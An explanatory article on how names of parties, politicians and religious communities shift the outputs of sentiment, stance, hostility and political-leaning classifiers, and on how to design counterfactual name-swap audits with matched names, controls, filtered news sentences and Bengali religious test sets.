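# Political and religious bias in opinion classifiers: how names of parties, leaders and communities shift predictions

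## What opinion classifiers do, and when a name should change their answer

An opinion classifier is a program that labels or scores the opinion in a text, for example as positive or negative, for or against, hostile or harmless, or left or right. Newspapers and social media companies use these programs to moderate comments. Political scientists use them to estimate support for a candidate, or attitudes toward a religious group, from more posts and articles than a team of people could read.

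Political and religious text is full of names, and names affect what opinion classifiers output. If one party's name replaces another's in a sentence and every other word stays the same, the score often changes, and sometimes the label does too. Some of these changes are correct, but some researchers build their tests on the rule that every such change is a bias. An audit that follows this rule counts correct changes as errors, so it measures something other than bias. Telling correct changes from biased ones takes some knowledge of how a classifier arrives at a label and a clear idea of what the label describes.

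### From a sentence to a label

A trained classifier learns from sentences that have been labeled by people or by a rule (for example, every tweet by a Republican politician counts as conservative). *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023), a guide for political scientists, suggests at least 1,000 to 2,000 examples for each topic. The program splits each sentence into words or pieces of words, represents each piece as numbers, and combines those numbers using many adjustable values called parameters. Training changes the parameters little by little so that the output for each example moves toward its label. The parameters then stay fixed, and the program applies the same arithmetic to a new sentence to produce a score, usually between 0 and 1, that serves as an estimate of how likely the label is to apply.

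A prompted language model needs no labelled examples. It is a general model that has already learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. The user describes the task in ordinary words and adds the sentence to be classified, and the model continues with a label. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave four language models the same instructions that human coders had received in an earlier study of Austrian election manifestos. The prompt asked whether a statement conveyed a positive or negative stance on immigration and multiculturalism, or was neutral or unclear. It also described each label; for example, approval of immigration counted as positive and a demand for less immigration as negative.

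The one-word reply also has a score behind it, because the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses among them, and at temperature zero it outputs the most probable piece nearly every time. Users normally see only the word, so a name can shift the probabilities quite far without anyone noticing unless the reply changes, for example from "neutral" to "negative".

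A trained classifier gives a label to every text that scores above an explicit threshold, which someone chooses. *Toxic Comments*, by Coral Project, describes a typical case. Coral makes comment software for news sites, and its filter uses scores from Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective stays active until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The filter's default threshold is 0.8. A reader whose comment exceeds it gets a warning and a chance to rewrite. If the new version still exceeds it, the comment goes to a moderator instead of being published. A classifier with three labels needs two thresholds. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) treated a sentence as neutral when the probability of positive sentiment fell between one third and two thirds.

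Whether changing a name changes the label depends on the score threshold for flagging a sentence, which a site administrator picks. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) ran four versions of one sentence through a model that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90, while the same sentence scored 0.80 with Katy Perry, 0.74 with Taylor Swift and 0.69 with Rihanna. A threshold of 0.75 would flag only the sentences about Timberlake and Perry. A threshold of 0.6 would flag all four, and a threshold of 0.95 would flag none.

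### How a party name becomes a shortcut

An invented example shows where such a spread can come from. Suppose a newspaper archive supplies 100 labelled sentences, 50 about each of two parties. The Harbour Party was in government during a scandal, so 40 of its sentences are negative and 10 are positive. The Meadow Party was in opposition and had a good year, so 10 of its sentences are negative and 40 are positive. A very simple classifier compares how often each word occurs in the negative and positive sentences.

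The word "Harbour" occurs in 40 of the 50 negative examples and 10 of the 50 positive ones. The classifier then scores a new sentence, "The Harbour Party opened its conference on Monday." The other words are equally common in both sets, so the party name alone makes the odds four to one in favour of negative, a score of 0.80. The same sentence about the Meadow Party scores 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels only the Harbour sentence negative, though neither sentence contains an opinion.

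Suppose the sentence now says that the party botched its conference. "Botched" expresses an opinion, and suppose it is nine times as common in negative examples as in positive ones. For Harbour, the odds that the sentence is negative are four times nine, or 36 to one, which gives a score of 0.97. For Meadow, they are nine divided by four, which gives a score of 0.69. A threshold of 0.5 correctly labels both sentences negative. The name shifts the score most when the rest of the sentence supplies the least evidence. Prabhakaran and colleagues found the same tendency in the real toxicity model they tested, where names tended to move a sentence's score more when its original score was lower, with a moderate correlation of −0.48.

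The party name in this example is a shortcut, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but is not what the label should measure. Shortcuts are hard to notice because they help on an ordinary test. If the test sentences come from the same archive, guessing from the party name alone is right 80% of the time. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses the example of restaurant reviews in which a number, α, sets how strongly pizza goes with praise and sushi with complaint. An α of zero means there is no link, and the newspaper archive above corresponds to an α of 0.6. In another town or another year of news, α can shrink or change sign, and a classifier that relies on "pizza" then fails. A classifier that relies on "delicious" mostly keeps working because the word's meaning has not changed.

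To look for shortcuts, auditors use counterfactual pairs, two versions of a text that differ only in a name or a community term (a word that names or signals a religious, caste or ethnic community). These pairs can reveal different things, which people often treat as the same.

Name sensitivity is the change in a prediction when only the name or community term changes. A classifier can be sensitive to names without favouring either party. For example, replacing Harbour with Meadow might raise the negative score by 0.2 in one sentence and lower it by 0.2 in the next. Even names with no reputation or political association can affect predictions. In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues swapped ordinary first names, such as Sharon for Erin, in tweets to airlines and ran them through three commercial sentiment services. The predictions should have stayed the same, but they changed in 2.4% of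 cases for Microsoft's service, 9.1% for Amazon's and 15.1% for Google's.

A directional gap is a difference in average prediction that consistently favours one party or community. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) reports one in prompted language models of the GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 generation. The models rated the same sentences more positively on average when the politician named was on the left, centre-left or centre, and more negatively when the politician was on the right or far right. Sensitivity to names makes a classifier unreliable even without a directional gap, but a directional gap also skews every total computed from its labels.

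A stereotype is a belief that ties a group to a particular trait, such as greed or violence. It can produce a gap, but only in sentences that touch on the trait, so an average over mixed sentences may miss it. A gap can also arise without a stereotype. The Harbour Party's low scores come from a year of bad headlines, not from a belief about its members. Stereotypes can also be present in the text itself. "The Jewish shopkeeper counted the money twice" echoes an old slander that is absent when "Jewish" is replaced with "Methodist", so a hostility classifier that scores the first version somewhat higher may be responding to a real difference in meaning.

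That last case shows that whether a correlation counts as a shortcut depends on what the label "should" measure. Eisenstein argues that no statistic can settle this. In the restaurant reviews, both "pizza" and "delicious" correlate with praise, and only someone who understands the task can say that one of the correlations is spurious. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, makes the same point when it describes invariance tests, which check whether predictions stay the same under a change that the analyst believes is irrelevant.

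### Four tasks that look alike

Burnham's example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" shows how the tasks differ. Its sentiment is positive, but its stance toward Trump is negative, and by most definitions it is not hostile. Its author is probably somewhere on the left, though a Republican who disliked Trump could have written it. All of these answers are correct, so a classifier for one task will seem wrong to someone who expects it to do another.

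**Sentiment of the text** is the positive or negative feeling that the words express, whoever or whatever they are about.

**Sentiment or stance toward a target** concerns the person, party or group that the text is about. Sentiment toward a target is the feeling expressed about that target in particular. Burnham defines stance as how the author would answer a proposition, such as whether Trump is doing a good job. Other researchers have used sentiment toward the target as a stand-in for stance, and Burnham objects to this. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" shows that the author will vote for Biden, but it could come from an enthusiast or from a dejected progressive who sees nobody better. The objection is sound, and a codebook should specify which of the two to label. The difference matters less for name swaps, because both labels are tied to a target and the same swaps are legitimate for both.

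**Hostility** has the least settled definition of the four. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that someone would probably leave the conversation. Under this definition, it makes little difference who the insult is aimed at. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, defines hate speech more narrowly, as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. Its list of protected characteristics includes religion, race and national origin, but not party or profession. "Death to all capitalists" is therefore labelled "non-hateful" in the test set, while the same words about Muslims would be hateful.

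Definitions of hate speech also differ in which characteristics they protect. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy lists religious affiliation and caste, while HateCheck lists religion but not caste. Neither includes political party. Meta's policy also covers only attacks on people, not on concepts or institutions, so replacing the name of a religion's followers with the name of the religion can change a sentence from forbidden to allowed.

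Some classifiers predict **the author's political leaning**, or that of the outlet behind an article. Names are often the evidence for this prediction. In *Detecting Political Biases of Named Entities and Hashtags on Twitter*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained a model on tweets by American politicians from 2019 and 2020, taking each label from the politician's party. The model gives every noun phrase and hashtag a score from liberal to conservative, then computes a tweet's score as a weighted average of these, ignoring the other words. Xiao and colleagues stress that this polarity is different from sentiment. Most of the phrases are neutral in feeling but still point to one side. For example, somebody who writes "pro-life" is likely to be conservative, and somebody who writes "pro-choice" is likely to be liberal. The model could not do its job if an auditor required it to give the same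 output whatever the names.

### The dispute over invariance

The argument for invariance, the rule that changing a name should never change the label, starts with cases few people would dispute. "I hate Katy Perry" and "I hate Taylor Swift" express the same feeling in the same way, and Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose classifier should score them alike. The gap of 0.21 between their highest and lowest toxicity scores reflects how people have written about the four singers, not anything in the sentence. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) reports a much worse case, in which a baseline toxicity model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Both sentences are neutral statements of fact, so a site that used this model to filter comments would silence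 people for mentioning that they are gay.

Elbouanani and colleagues apply a strict form of the rule to sentiment toward a target. Their example is "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict." The sentence gives X credit, and a reliable classifier should find the same sentiment toward the target whatever name replaces X. But a sentence that mentions "US President Donald Trump" becomes false or odd with another politician's name. They therefore apply the rule only to 450 sentences, selected with a decision diagram, in which swapping names produces nothing misleading or ungrammatical.

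In some other sentences, the name should change the score. Prabhakaran and colleagues give the best-known example, which is that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores. The name in these sentences describes "he", as an adjective would. In "I hate X", the verb expresses the feeling and X only identifies its target.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to make this exact. They define a word's "probability of necessity" as the chance that the correct label would change if a different word that fits the context replaced it. In a review that calls Spielberg's new film brilliant, the probability is about zero for "Spielberg", since the review is positive whoever directed the film. They call such a feature irrelevant. Where the probability is high, as it usually is for the word "not", they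 call the feature necessary. The value depends on the sentence, so an audit can't rely on a list of names that are safe to swap everywhere. For example, "Titanic" is irrelevant in most film reviews but necessary in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

The two kinds of feature also need different tests. If a name is irrelevant, an auditor can swap it for another and count every changed prediction as an error. That test doesn't work for a necessary name, because a good classifier should change its prediction when the name changes. The auditor instead needs to check whether the classifier uses the name together with its context or predicts the same label whenever the name appears. A typical failure would be predicting "negative" for every sentence that mentions Hitler, including sentences from history lessons.

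Prabhakaran and colleagues defend their method by arguing that trends over a whole collection of sentences still indicate bias, even if the assumption fails in single ones. This seems right for the sentences they used. They replaced "he" or "she" in comments with names, and a pronoun carries almost no description, so the evaluation must lie elsewhere in the sentence. The defence would be weaker for a collection full of comparisons, which are common in political argument. Sarcasm is harder still, because "Another triumph for X" may be sincere or scathing depending on X's record, even though X is the target of the sentence and not a description of somebody else. Strict invariance would prevent a classifier from using X's identity, the one piece of information that settles which reading is meant.

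A party label that tells the reader who is speaking, known as a party cue, can help in a similar way. Vallejo Vera and Driggers discuss the statement "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants," which could be a promise of help or a threat. A promise is more likely from a left-leaning party and a threat from a right-leaning one, and a careful human reader would use that knowledge. Vallejo Vera and Driggers accept that a language model may use it too, if what the model has learned about the parties is correct. Nobody can check that properly, because nobody can read through the training text. Vallejo Vera and Driggers also found that the models relied more on party cues than human coders did, even when explicitly told to ignore them. It is sensible to let a cue decide how an ambiguous statement is read, but not to let it overrule a clear one.

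Burnham goes further and defines stance detection so that the correct label is the one a human reader with the relevant background would infer. Two tweets in a widely used test set both side with Univision, a Spanish-language broadcaster that was in a dispute with Trump, but they have different labels. The annotators of one seem to have known about the dispute and marked it as against Trump, while the annotators of the other seem not to have known and marked it neutral. Human coders also disagreed more when Trump's name was missing. In Burnham's own data, they disagreed on 34.0% of the documents that did not mention him and 19.5% of those that did. These figures show that it helps to know who a text is about, but not that the person's reputation should affect the label.

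Using knowledge about named people is easiest to justify when the task is to place an article on the political spectrum. In *MEAN*, Li and Goldwasser (2021) compare two reports on Trump's 2020 impeachment trial. The left-leaning HuffPost quotes Adam Schiff, the Democrat who led the prosecution, at length and without comment. The right-leaning Fox News describes his speech as monotonous and laborious. Those negative words reveal the second article's leaning only to someone who knows that they apply to Schiff and that Schiff is a Democrat. If the same passage named a Republican senator instead, the natural guess would be that the outlet leans left.

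Li and Goldwasser tested the idea on about 10,000 news articles labelled left, centre or right. A model that used the text alone classified 74.6% of them correctly. A version with representations of the people and organisations in each article, learned from Wikipedia and the news text, reached 78.2%. Removing only the knowledge about people and organisations lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, to 76.7%, so part of the gain came from other changes to the model. With a stronger representation of the words, the full gain was less than one point (80.1% to 80.9%). The benefit is therefore modest, and it shrinks as the model gets better at representing the surrounding text. It also does not justify classifying by name alone, since left and right outlets both write about Schiff often.

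Garg and colleagues, who measure fairness by swapping identity terms, warn that some pairs of comments should not get equal toxicity scores. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult in online forums, while "That's so straight" is not. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and point out that forcing equal scores on them can hurt the group the insult targets. They therefore require equal scores mainly for comments that people have judged harmless, since these usually stay harmless when another group is named. A toxic comment may rely on a stereotype about one group, in which case swapping the group removes what made it toxic. This rule of thumb misses some cases, such as a harmless sentence about a shopkeeper counting the money twice that becomes a stereotype when the group changes, but it protects the people who most need protection from false alarms.

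### What the label describes

Specifying whether a label describes the words, the target or the author resolves most of the disagreement. If it describes the words, as a sentiment label does, a name should change the label only when it expresses part of the evaluation. The name does so when someone is compared to Hitler, but not in "I hate Katy Perry", where "hate" expresses the evaluation.

If the label describes an attitude toward a target, the target's name can occur in both the sentence and the question put to the classifier. For example, the question might be whether the author supports Biden, and the sentence might be "I'm voting for Joe Biden". Changing Biden to Trump only in the sentence changes the correct answer from yes to no, but if the name changes in both places, the answer should still be yes. An auditor who swaps names in the sentence and forgets the question will record a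 correct change as bias.

Whether a sentence is hostile depends on both its words and its target, and the written definition of hostility determines how much the target matters. Under a rudeness standard, changing the target should almost never matter unless the new term introduces a slur or a stereotype. Under a hate speech standard, replacing a party with a religious community can make a non-hateful sentence hateful, but replacing one religious community with another in the same explicit attack cannot.

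If the label describes the author, names are legitimate evidence, but how much evidence they provide depends on the sentence. Praise for a Democrat suggests a different political leaning from praise for a Republican. A bare report that one of them gave a speech on Tuesday provides little evidence of the author's leaning, even if a model like the one by Xiao and colleagues will give it a score.

These rules don't settle some cases, mainly ambiguous statements with a party cue and sarcasm that readers can recognise only from someone's reputation. For these, whoever writes the codebook has to decide before the test whether background knowledge counts, because afterwards it is too easy to call an awkward result legitimate. The table gives the expected behaviour for all other cases.

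| Task | A changed name may change the label when | A changed name may not change the label when |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of the text | the name carries the evaluation ("he is like Hitler", "he is like Gandhi") | the name only identifies someone ("I hate X") |
| Sentiment or stance toward a target | the sentence now concerns someone other than the target in the question, or a party cue settles an ambiguous statement and the codebook allows context | the new name replaces the old one in both the sentence and the question, and the wording makes the attitude clear |
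| Hostility | the swap crosses the border of the protected groups in the definition, or brings in or removes a slur or stereotype | the sentence is harmless with either name, or the same explicit attack falls on another group with the same protection |
| Author's political leaning | praise or blame moves from one political side to the other, or the term itself signals a side ("pro-life", "pro-choice") | the text mentions the name in passing and takes no side |

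## Choosing the names, terms and test sentences

A test for name sensitivity starts from two lists, one of names and one of sentences with a slot for a name. Software puts every name into every sentence. Elbouanani and colleagues combined 1,319 politicians with 450 sentences, which gave 593,550 texts in each language. A large test set does not make up for badly chosen names or sentences, because one faulty sentence produces 1,319 faulty texts.

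### Matching the names

If an auditor compares a male president with a little-known female mayor from another party, a gap between their scores could come from party, fame, office or gender. The auditor therefore looks for people from different parties who are similar in the other respects, such as two male British prime ministers.

A politician's fame can affect the result because a classifier can only learn associations with names that appear in its training data. Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024), in *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, audited their own Polish sentiment model with the names of 24 politicians. One politician appeared in 71 of the labelled texts and two appeared in none, with a median of 8.5 texts per politician. A middling score for an obscure politician may mean only that the model has learned nothing about that person.

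Researchers need a written rule for choosing names, because they can easily pick the politicians most likely to produce a gap without meaning to. Plisiecki and colleagues took names from October and November 2023 polls on trust in politicians. Elbouanani and colleagues favoured the politicians mentioned most in a large news archive. Prabhakaran and colleagues chose controversial people, judged by how often Wikipedia editors changed their pages. Choosing controversial people is fine for showing that names can affect a score, but it probably overstates the effect of an ordinary name.

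A good selection rule can still produce an unbalanced list. The list taken from Polish polls had only two women. In the analysis of names alone, the difference between women and men was almost 10 points out of 100, larger than the difference between any party and the ruling coalition, but an estimate based on two women is weak evidence. Elbouanani and colleagues balanced their list across countries and political alignments but could not also balance gender without discarding much of the data. Men make up 75% of their list and 90% of its far-right politicians, so part of any far-right gap could come from male names. Comparing men only with men would remove that explanation.

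Holding office causes a similar problem. When Plisiecki and colleagues ran their audit, one coalition had been governing Poland, and its politicians scored lower than those of every opposition group, from the left to the far right. The lower scores could reflect a bias against that coalition or against whoever is in power. Including names from an earlier government of another party would help to separate the two.

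Even a politician's party can be uncertain. Wikidata, the public database that Elbouanani and colleagues used, links Donald Trump to the Republican, Democratic and Reform parties. They used the affiliation Wikidata marks as preferred or, if none was marked, the most recent one. When a party had several political alignments, they averaged them and rounded away from the centre, so a party listed as both centre and centre-right counted as centre-right. An audit should record such decisions because they determine who is counted in each group.

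Party and community names need matching too. A party name that contains "Freedom" or "Justice" adds a positive word to the sentence, and an abbreviation may score differently from the full name. Community terms should have the same grammatical form and refer to the same kind of thing, so "Muslims" pairs with "Hindus", not "Hinduism".

### What the controls isolate

When a sentence scores differently depending on which of two politicians it names, the auditor needs versions that mention neither to tell whether one name raises the score or the other lowers it.

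A **pronoun** keeps the sentence intact and reveals only the person's gender. The difference between the classifier's predictions with "he" and with a name is the whole effect of using that name.

Replacing the name with a general term, such as "the politician" or "the residents", shows how the model scores the rest of the sentence when it refers to nobody in particular. Plisiecki and colleagues also tested their model on names alone, which isolates the score it gives to the name itself.

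An **invented name** separates the effect of a person's reputation from the effect of having that kind of name in the sentence. Elbouanani and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a fictional counterpart to each politician, with the same gender, birth year and country of origin.

Suppose a classifier gives "He cut the budget" a negativity score of 0.40. Replacing "He" with an invented name raises the score to 0.46, and using a real politician's name raises it to 0.58. Adding a name of that kind accounts for the first 0.06 of the increase, and who the politician is, including how famous they are, accounts for the other 0.12.

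Even invented names have associations. Elbouanani and colleagues found that the fictional names with the most negative scores were mostly non-Western, and "Vladimir" was especially common among them. They recommend checking that neither the first name nor the surname is politically charged.

The unedited original is a poor control. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, replaced the names in tweets with common names from different countries. Predicted sentiment became more negative for every country in their results, including English-speaking ones. They suspect this happened because the edited tweets no longer quite resemble real ones. Comparing two edited versions is safer, since both have been through the same process.

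### Templates or real text

A template is a short sentence written for the test, such as "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]", from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a test set for gender and race bias. Templates are easy to write, and the writer knows the correct label and can make sure that every name fits. Templates also contain nothing that identifies a particular person.

However, template sentences rarely resemble what people write. A template usually expresses one idea in a few words, while a real political comment may combine an argument, a joke and insults. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that the Equity Evaluation Corpus cannot reveal stereotyped associations involving words outside its templates.

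The wording of a template can also change the result. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) took seven templates from that corpus and wrote 40 variants with much the same meaning. Some only added an exclamation mark, while others changed the phrasing, for example from "The conversation with [person] was" to "My exchange with [person] was". For each variant, they tested whether a sentiment model scored sentences about men and women differently.

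The verdict changed for 13 of the 40 variants. In nine cases a significant difference in favour of men disappeared, in three one appeared, and in one the difference reversed to favour women. Twelve of the 13 changes were therefore only between significant and not significant, and a small change in the scores can cause that. This is weaker evidence than 13 reversals would be, and it comes from a single small model and a test of gender. Still, an auditor using one template would have reported one verdict without knowing that another wording gave a different one. In the toxicity tests, which used terms for identity groups, rewording reduced the measured differences in false alarms by 25% and more than doubled the differences in missed toxic sentences.

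Current models are also sensitive to wording, though not always in the same way. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested how two commercial models rated places, including how intelligent their inhabitants are. Neither model showed less bias under the original wording than under the variants, so there was no sign that their developers had trained them to pass the test. But in one setting, GPT-6 Luna refused 10% of the intelligence ratings under the original wording and 61% when the rating scale was reversed. If an auditor drops refusals, a new wording can change which texts remain in the comparison.

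Templates may also exaggerate the size of an effect. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measured how far apart two versions of a sentence lie in a language model's internal representations when only a demographic term differs. After another model paraphrased the templates into more natural sentences, the versions remained easy to tell apart, but the distance between them fell by roughly half, and by more in some cases (from 8.3 to 2.8 for gender in one model). This does not show that gaps in a classifier's labels would also halve, but it is a reason not to treat a gap measured on templates as an estimate of the gap in real text.

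The alternative is to take sentences from the text that the classifier will read. Barriere and Cifuentes used software to find people's names in 8,891 English tweets. They replaced each name with a random common name of the same gender, making 50 versions of every tweet for each country. This method needs no labels, and the test sentences include slang, insults and untidy grammar. However, the software can miss names or mistake other words for names, nobody knows the correct label, and real sentences often contain details that fit only the original person.

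A language model can also write the test sentences. *BTC-SAM* (2025) asks a model for short sentences that link a social group to a given concept, then asks it to replace the group with another. These sentences are more varied than a handful of templates, but they are not a sample of ordinary text, because the prompt asks for stereotypes. Swapping the group may also remove the stereotype that justified the original label.

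The best choice of test sentences depends on the claim. Templates, each written in several wordings, can show that a name affects the score when the rest of the sentence stays the same. Measuring how much this matters on a particular newspaper's comment page requires real text. That text should include sentences with little emotion, because in the Polish audit, scores varied between politicians more than three times as much in neutral sentences as in political ones.

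### Replacing pronouns in real comments

Prabhakaran and colleagues developed a simple way to put names into real text. It has four steps.

1. Collect comments from the places where people would use the classifier. They used Facebook comments on politicians' posts, Facebook comments on other public figures' posts, Reddit, and the forums of Fitocracy, a fitness site.
2. Keep comments of at most 50 words that contain a third-person singular pronoun such as "he" or "she". Draw 1,000 at random from each source, with a balance of male and female pronouns.
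3. Choose one pronoun in each comment as the slot.
4. Put each name from the list into the slot, and run every version through the classifier along with the original.

They searched for comments containing pronouns and replaced those with names, rather than searching for comments that already contained names. People write about different things depending on whom they are discussing, so a search for German politicians would mostly find comments about Germany. Pronouns avoid this problem, and most languages have only a few to search for. Japanese and Malay are exceptions because their pronouns do not form a short fixed list.

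The method works best when a comment has only one pronoun. Replacing only the first pronoun in "She forgot her notes" with "Donald Trump" gives "Donald Trump forgot her notes". A pronoun may also refer to someone named earlier. "Obama spoke and he was brilliant" praises Obama, but replacing "he" with "Trump" makes it praise Trump instead. An auditor should read a sample of the edited comments and remove cases like these.

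### Filtering news sentences

News sentences need a stricter check because journalists usually explain who people are. A typical failure is to replace Trump's name in "US President Donald Trump" with another politician's. An auditor then cannot tell whether the classifier reacted to the new name or to its mismatch with the title.

Elbouanani and colleagues took their sentences from a collection of European news sentences already labelled for sentiment toward the person each was about. They first checked whether anything in the sentence identified that person, such as an event, a title or a unique role. They rejected a sentence about Merkel's coalition talks with Germany's Social Democrats, since a politician from another country could not hold such talks. They also rejected one that called Christine Lagarde the director of the International Monetary Fund.

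They then checked whether a different politician could have the same relationship with anyone else mentioned in the sentence. A sentence that criticised José Manuel Barroso, then president of the European Commission, for agreeing to meet the president of Uzbekistan passed, because many politicians could hold such a meeting. A sentence about "Merkozy", a nickname for Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy as a pair, failed. The final set had 150 positive, 150 negative and 150 neutral sentences.

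The filter is sensible, but some of its decisions are debatable. For example, it accepts a sentence reporting a recommendation that "Mussolini and Hitler develop closer ties". That sentence is impossible for any politician born after 1945, and the link to Hitler implies something about whoever is named. The filter checks each sentence once, but whether a swap is valid also depends on the new name. Checking all 593,550 combinations by hand is not feasible, but an auditor could record each politician's dates, country and offices and use them to exclude impossible combinations automatically.

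### Grammar, spelling and ambiguous names

The new name must also fit the grammar. Elbouanani and colleagues wrote a male and a female version of each of the 450 sentences. In English this mostly means changing words like "his" to "her", but in Arabic the verb changes as well. Translation software cannot choose the right form if the sentence contains only a slot marked "X", so the researchers put in a clearly male or female name, such as John or Mary, translated the sentence, and restored the slot. Native speakers checked the results and corrected mistakes.

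Automatic word choice can introduce errors. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a system in which a language model chooses the replacement word. An example in the system's instructions replaces "Christians" with "Buddhist" in "The Christians gathered for worship", which loses the plural. This error shows why the system needs its later step, which checks that the edited sentence is still grammatical and factually correct.

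Spelling variants affect how test sentences are found and edited. When building a Bengali test set for *Toward Cultural Bias Evaluation Datasets*, Das, Guha and Semaan (2023) searched for both the older and the revised spelling of "Bangladeshi", since they would have missed part of the text with only one. The two versions of an edited sentence should use equally current spellings, or the classifier may react to an old-fashioned spelling instead of the community.

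Swapping names is harder in mixed-language text. A post may switch between Hindi and English, or spell Bengali words in Latin letters in several ways. If the original name is in Latin letters and the new one is in Bengali script, the swap changes the script as well as the person. Both names should use the script of the original post, in spellings that people use, and someone who writes in that mixture should read the results. The set by Das and colleagues represents the mainstream written Bengali of Bangladesh and India, so a good result on it is weak evidence of how a classifier handles mixed posts.

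Some names are ambiguous. Barriere and Cifuentes mention Claude, which can be a man's or a woman's name, and Jane, which software would tag as female even when it is a man's surname. In Poland, "Kaczyński" may mean Jarosław, the party leader, or his twin brother Lech, the former president. Plisiecki and colleagues read the training texts that contained each surname to see whom they were about, but warn that some texts about Lech may have been included. Using full names in test sentences prevents most of this confusion.

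### One sentence in six versions

An invented sentence reads, "Conservative leader David Cameron gave a muddled answer on the podcast, and his colleagues looked embarrassed." The correct label for sentiment toward the politician is negative. An auditor wants to compare Cameron with Gordon Brown, a Labour politician who was also a British prime minister.

| Version | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
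| Conservative leader Gordon Brown gave a muddled answer on the podcast, and his colleagues looked embarrassed. | Reject | Brown led the Labour Party, so the title is false. |
| Gordon Brown gave a muddled answer on the podcast, and his colleagues looked embarrassed. | Keep | Nothing in the sentence conflicts with the name. |
| He gave a muddled answer on the podcast, and his colleagues looked embarrassed. | Keep | This is the pronoun control. |
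| Martin Halewick gave a muddled answer on the podcast, and his colleagues looked embarrassed. | Keep | This is the invented-name control, provided that a search finds no public figure with that name. |
| Theresa May gave a muddled answer on the podcast, and his colleagues looked embarrassed. | Reject | "His" does not fit. |
| Winston Churchill gave a muddled answer on the podcast, and his colleagues looked embarrassed. | Reject | Churchill died decades before podcasts existed. |

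The auditor should also delete the title "Conservative leader" from the original sentence. If Cameron keeps it and Brown has no title, the two versions differ by a party cue as well as a name.

Changing "his" to "her" makes the version with May grammatical, but it still cannot be used to compare parties, because she and Cameron belong to the same party. It could help show whether the classifier treats a woman and a man from one party differently. Churchill matches Cameron in gender, country, office and party, and only the mention of a podcast, which did not exist in his lifetime, rules him out.

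### Religion, named and unnamed

Religious terms are harder to swap because other words in the sentence often depend on them. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) gives the example "The statue of Christ is magnificent in the church." Changing only one word puts a statue of Vishnu in a church or a statue of Christ in a temple. Lohia's method changes such words together and uses a grammar checker and language models to remove unrealistic results. It also produces versions that change gender and religion at once. These may help find unstable predictions but cannot show which change was responsible.

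A swap can also change the correct label. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, discuss a hateful post that tells Mexicans to go back to their countries. Replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" leaves the same kind of attack, but with "women" the post no longer makes sense as one. To find such cases automatically, they used the language model GPT-2 to estimate each sentence's probability and kept a swap only if the new sentence was at least as probable as the original.

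Three annotators, all co-authors of the paper, tested the idea on 500 posts in which the original group was the most probable. With the group removed from each post, they picked the right one out of four 74.88% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. When they had to choose the better of two swaps, they agreed with the model only 63.07% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The filter seems good at recognising posts that depend on a stereotype, but much less reliable at choosing a replacement. It may also reject small communities because their names are rare. An auditor could use it to decide which swaps a person should read, but not which ones are valid.

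Das and colleagues built the explicit part of their Bengali set from existing sentences, including some from Wikipedia, literature and legal documents. They searched for sentences that mentioned Hindus or Muslims, left out those with several identity words, and replaced one community with the other. This produced 11,724 religious pairs, and they checked a sample for grammar. A grammatical pair can still be invalid. "Panam has always been a Hindu dominated area" becomes a claim that Muslims have always dominated the same place, and the two claims cannot both be true. The filter that Elbouanani and colleagues used for news would probably reject this example.

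People often reveal their religion through their names and the words they use for relatives, and a classifier may respond to these even if it treats the words "Hindu" and "Muslim" alike. Das and colleagues therefore made a second part with such names and words. They began with lists from a 1972 study of Hindu and Muslim Bengali. Too many of its Hindu surnames came from dominant castes, which would have made the test of religion partly a test of caste, so they added names such as Das and Barman that are common in underprivileged castes. For current names they used a Bangladeshi university's published admission results, and mixed first names and surnames at random to protect the applicants' privacy.

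For each religion, the final lists have 20 female and 20 male names, plus five female and five male kinship terms. An elder sister, for example, is *didi* in Hindu families and *apa* in Muslim ones. Das and colleagues put all 100 entries into 12 templates, such as "[Person] goes to the school in our neighborhood", to make 1,200 sentences. Because there are only 12 templates, Seshadri and colleagues' findings on rewording apply here too, and an auditor should add reworded variants.

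A third part uses everyday vocabulary. Bengali has two common words for water, *jol* and *pani*, and the 1972 study associates the first with Hindus and the second with Muslims. There are similar pairs for salt (*nun* and *lobon*), bath (*snan* and *gosol*) and invitation (*nemontonno* and *daoat*). Das and colleagues listed ten such pairs and swapped the words in existing sentences to make 8,834 sentence pairs. The meaning stays the same, so a sentiment or hostility score should not change.

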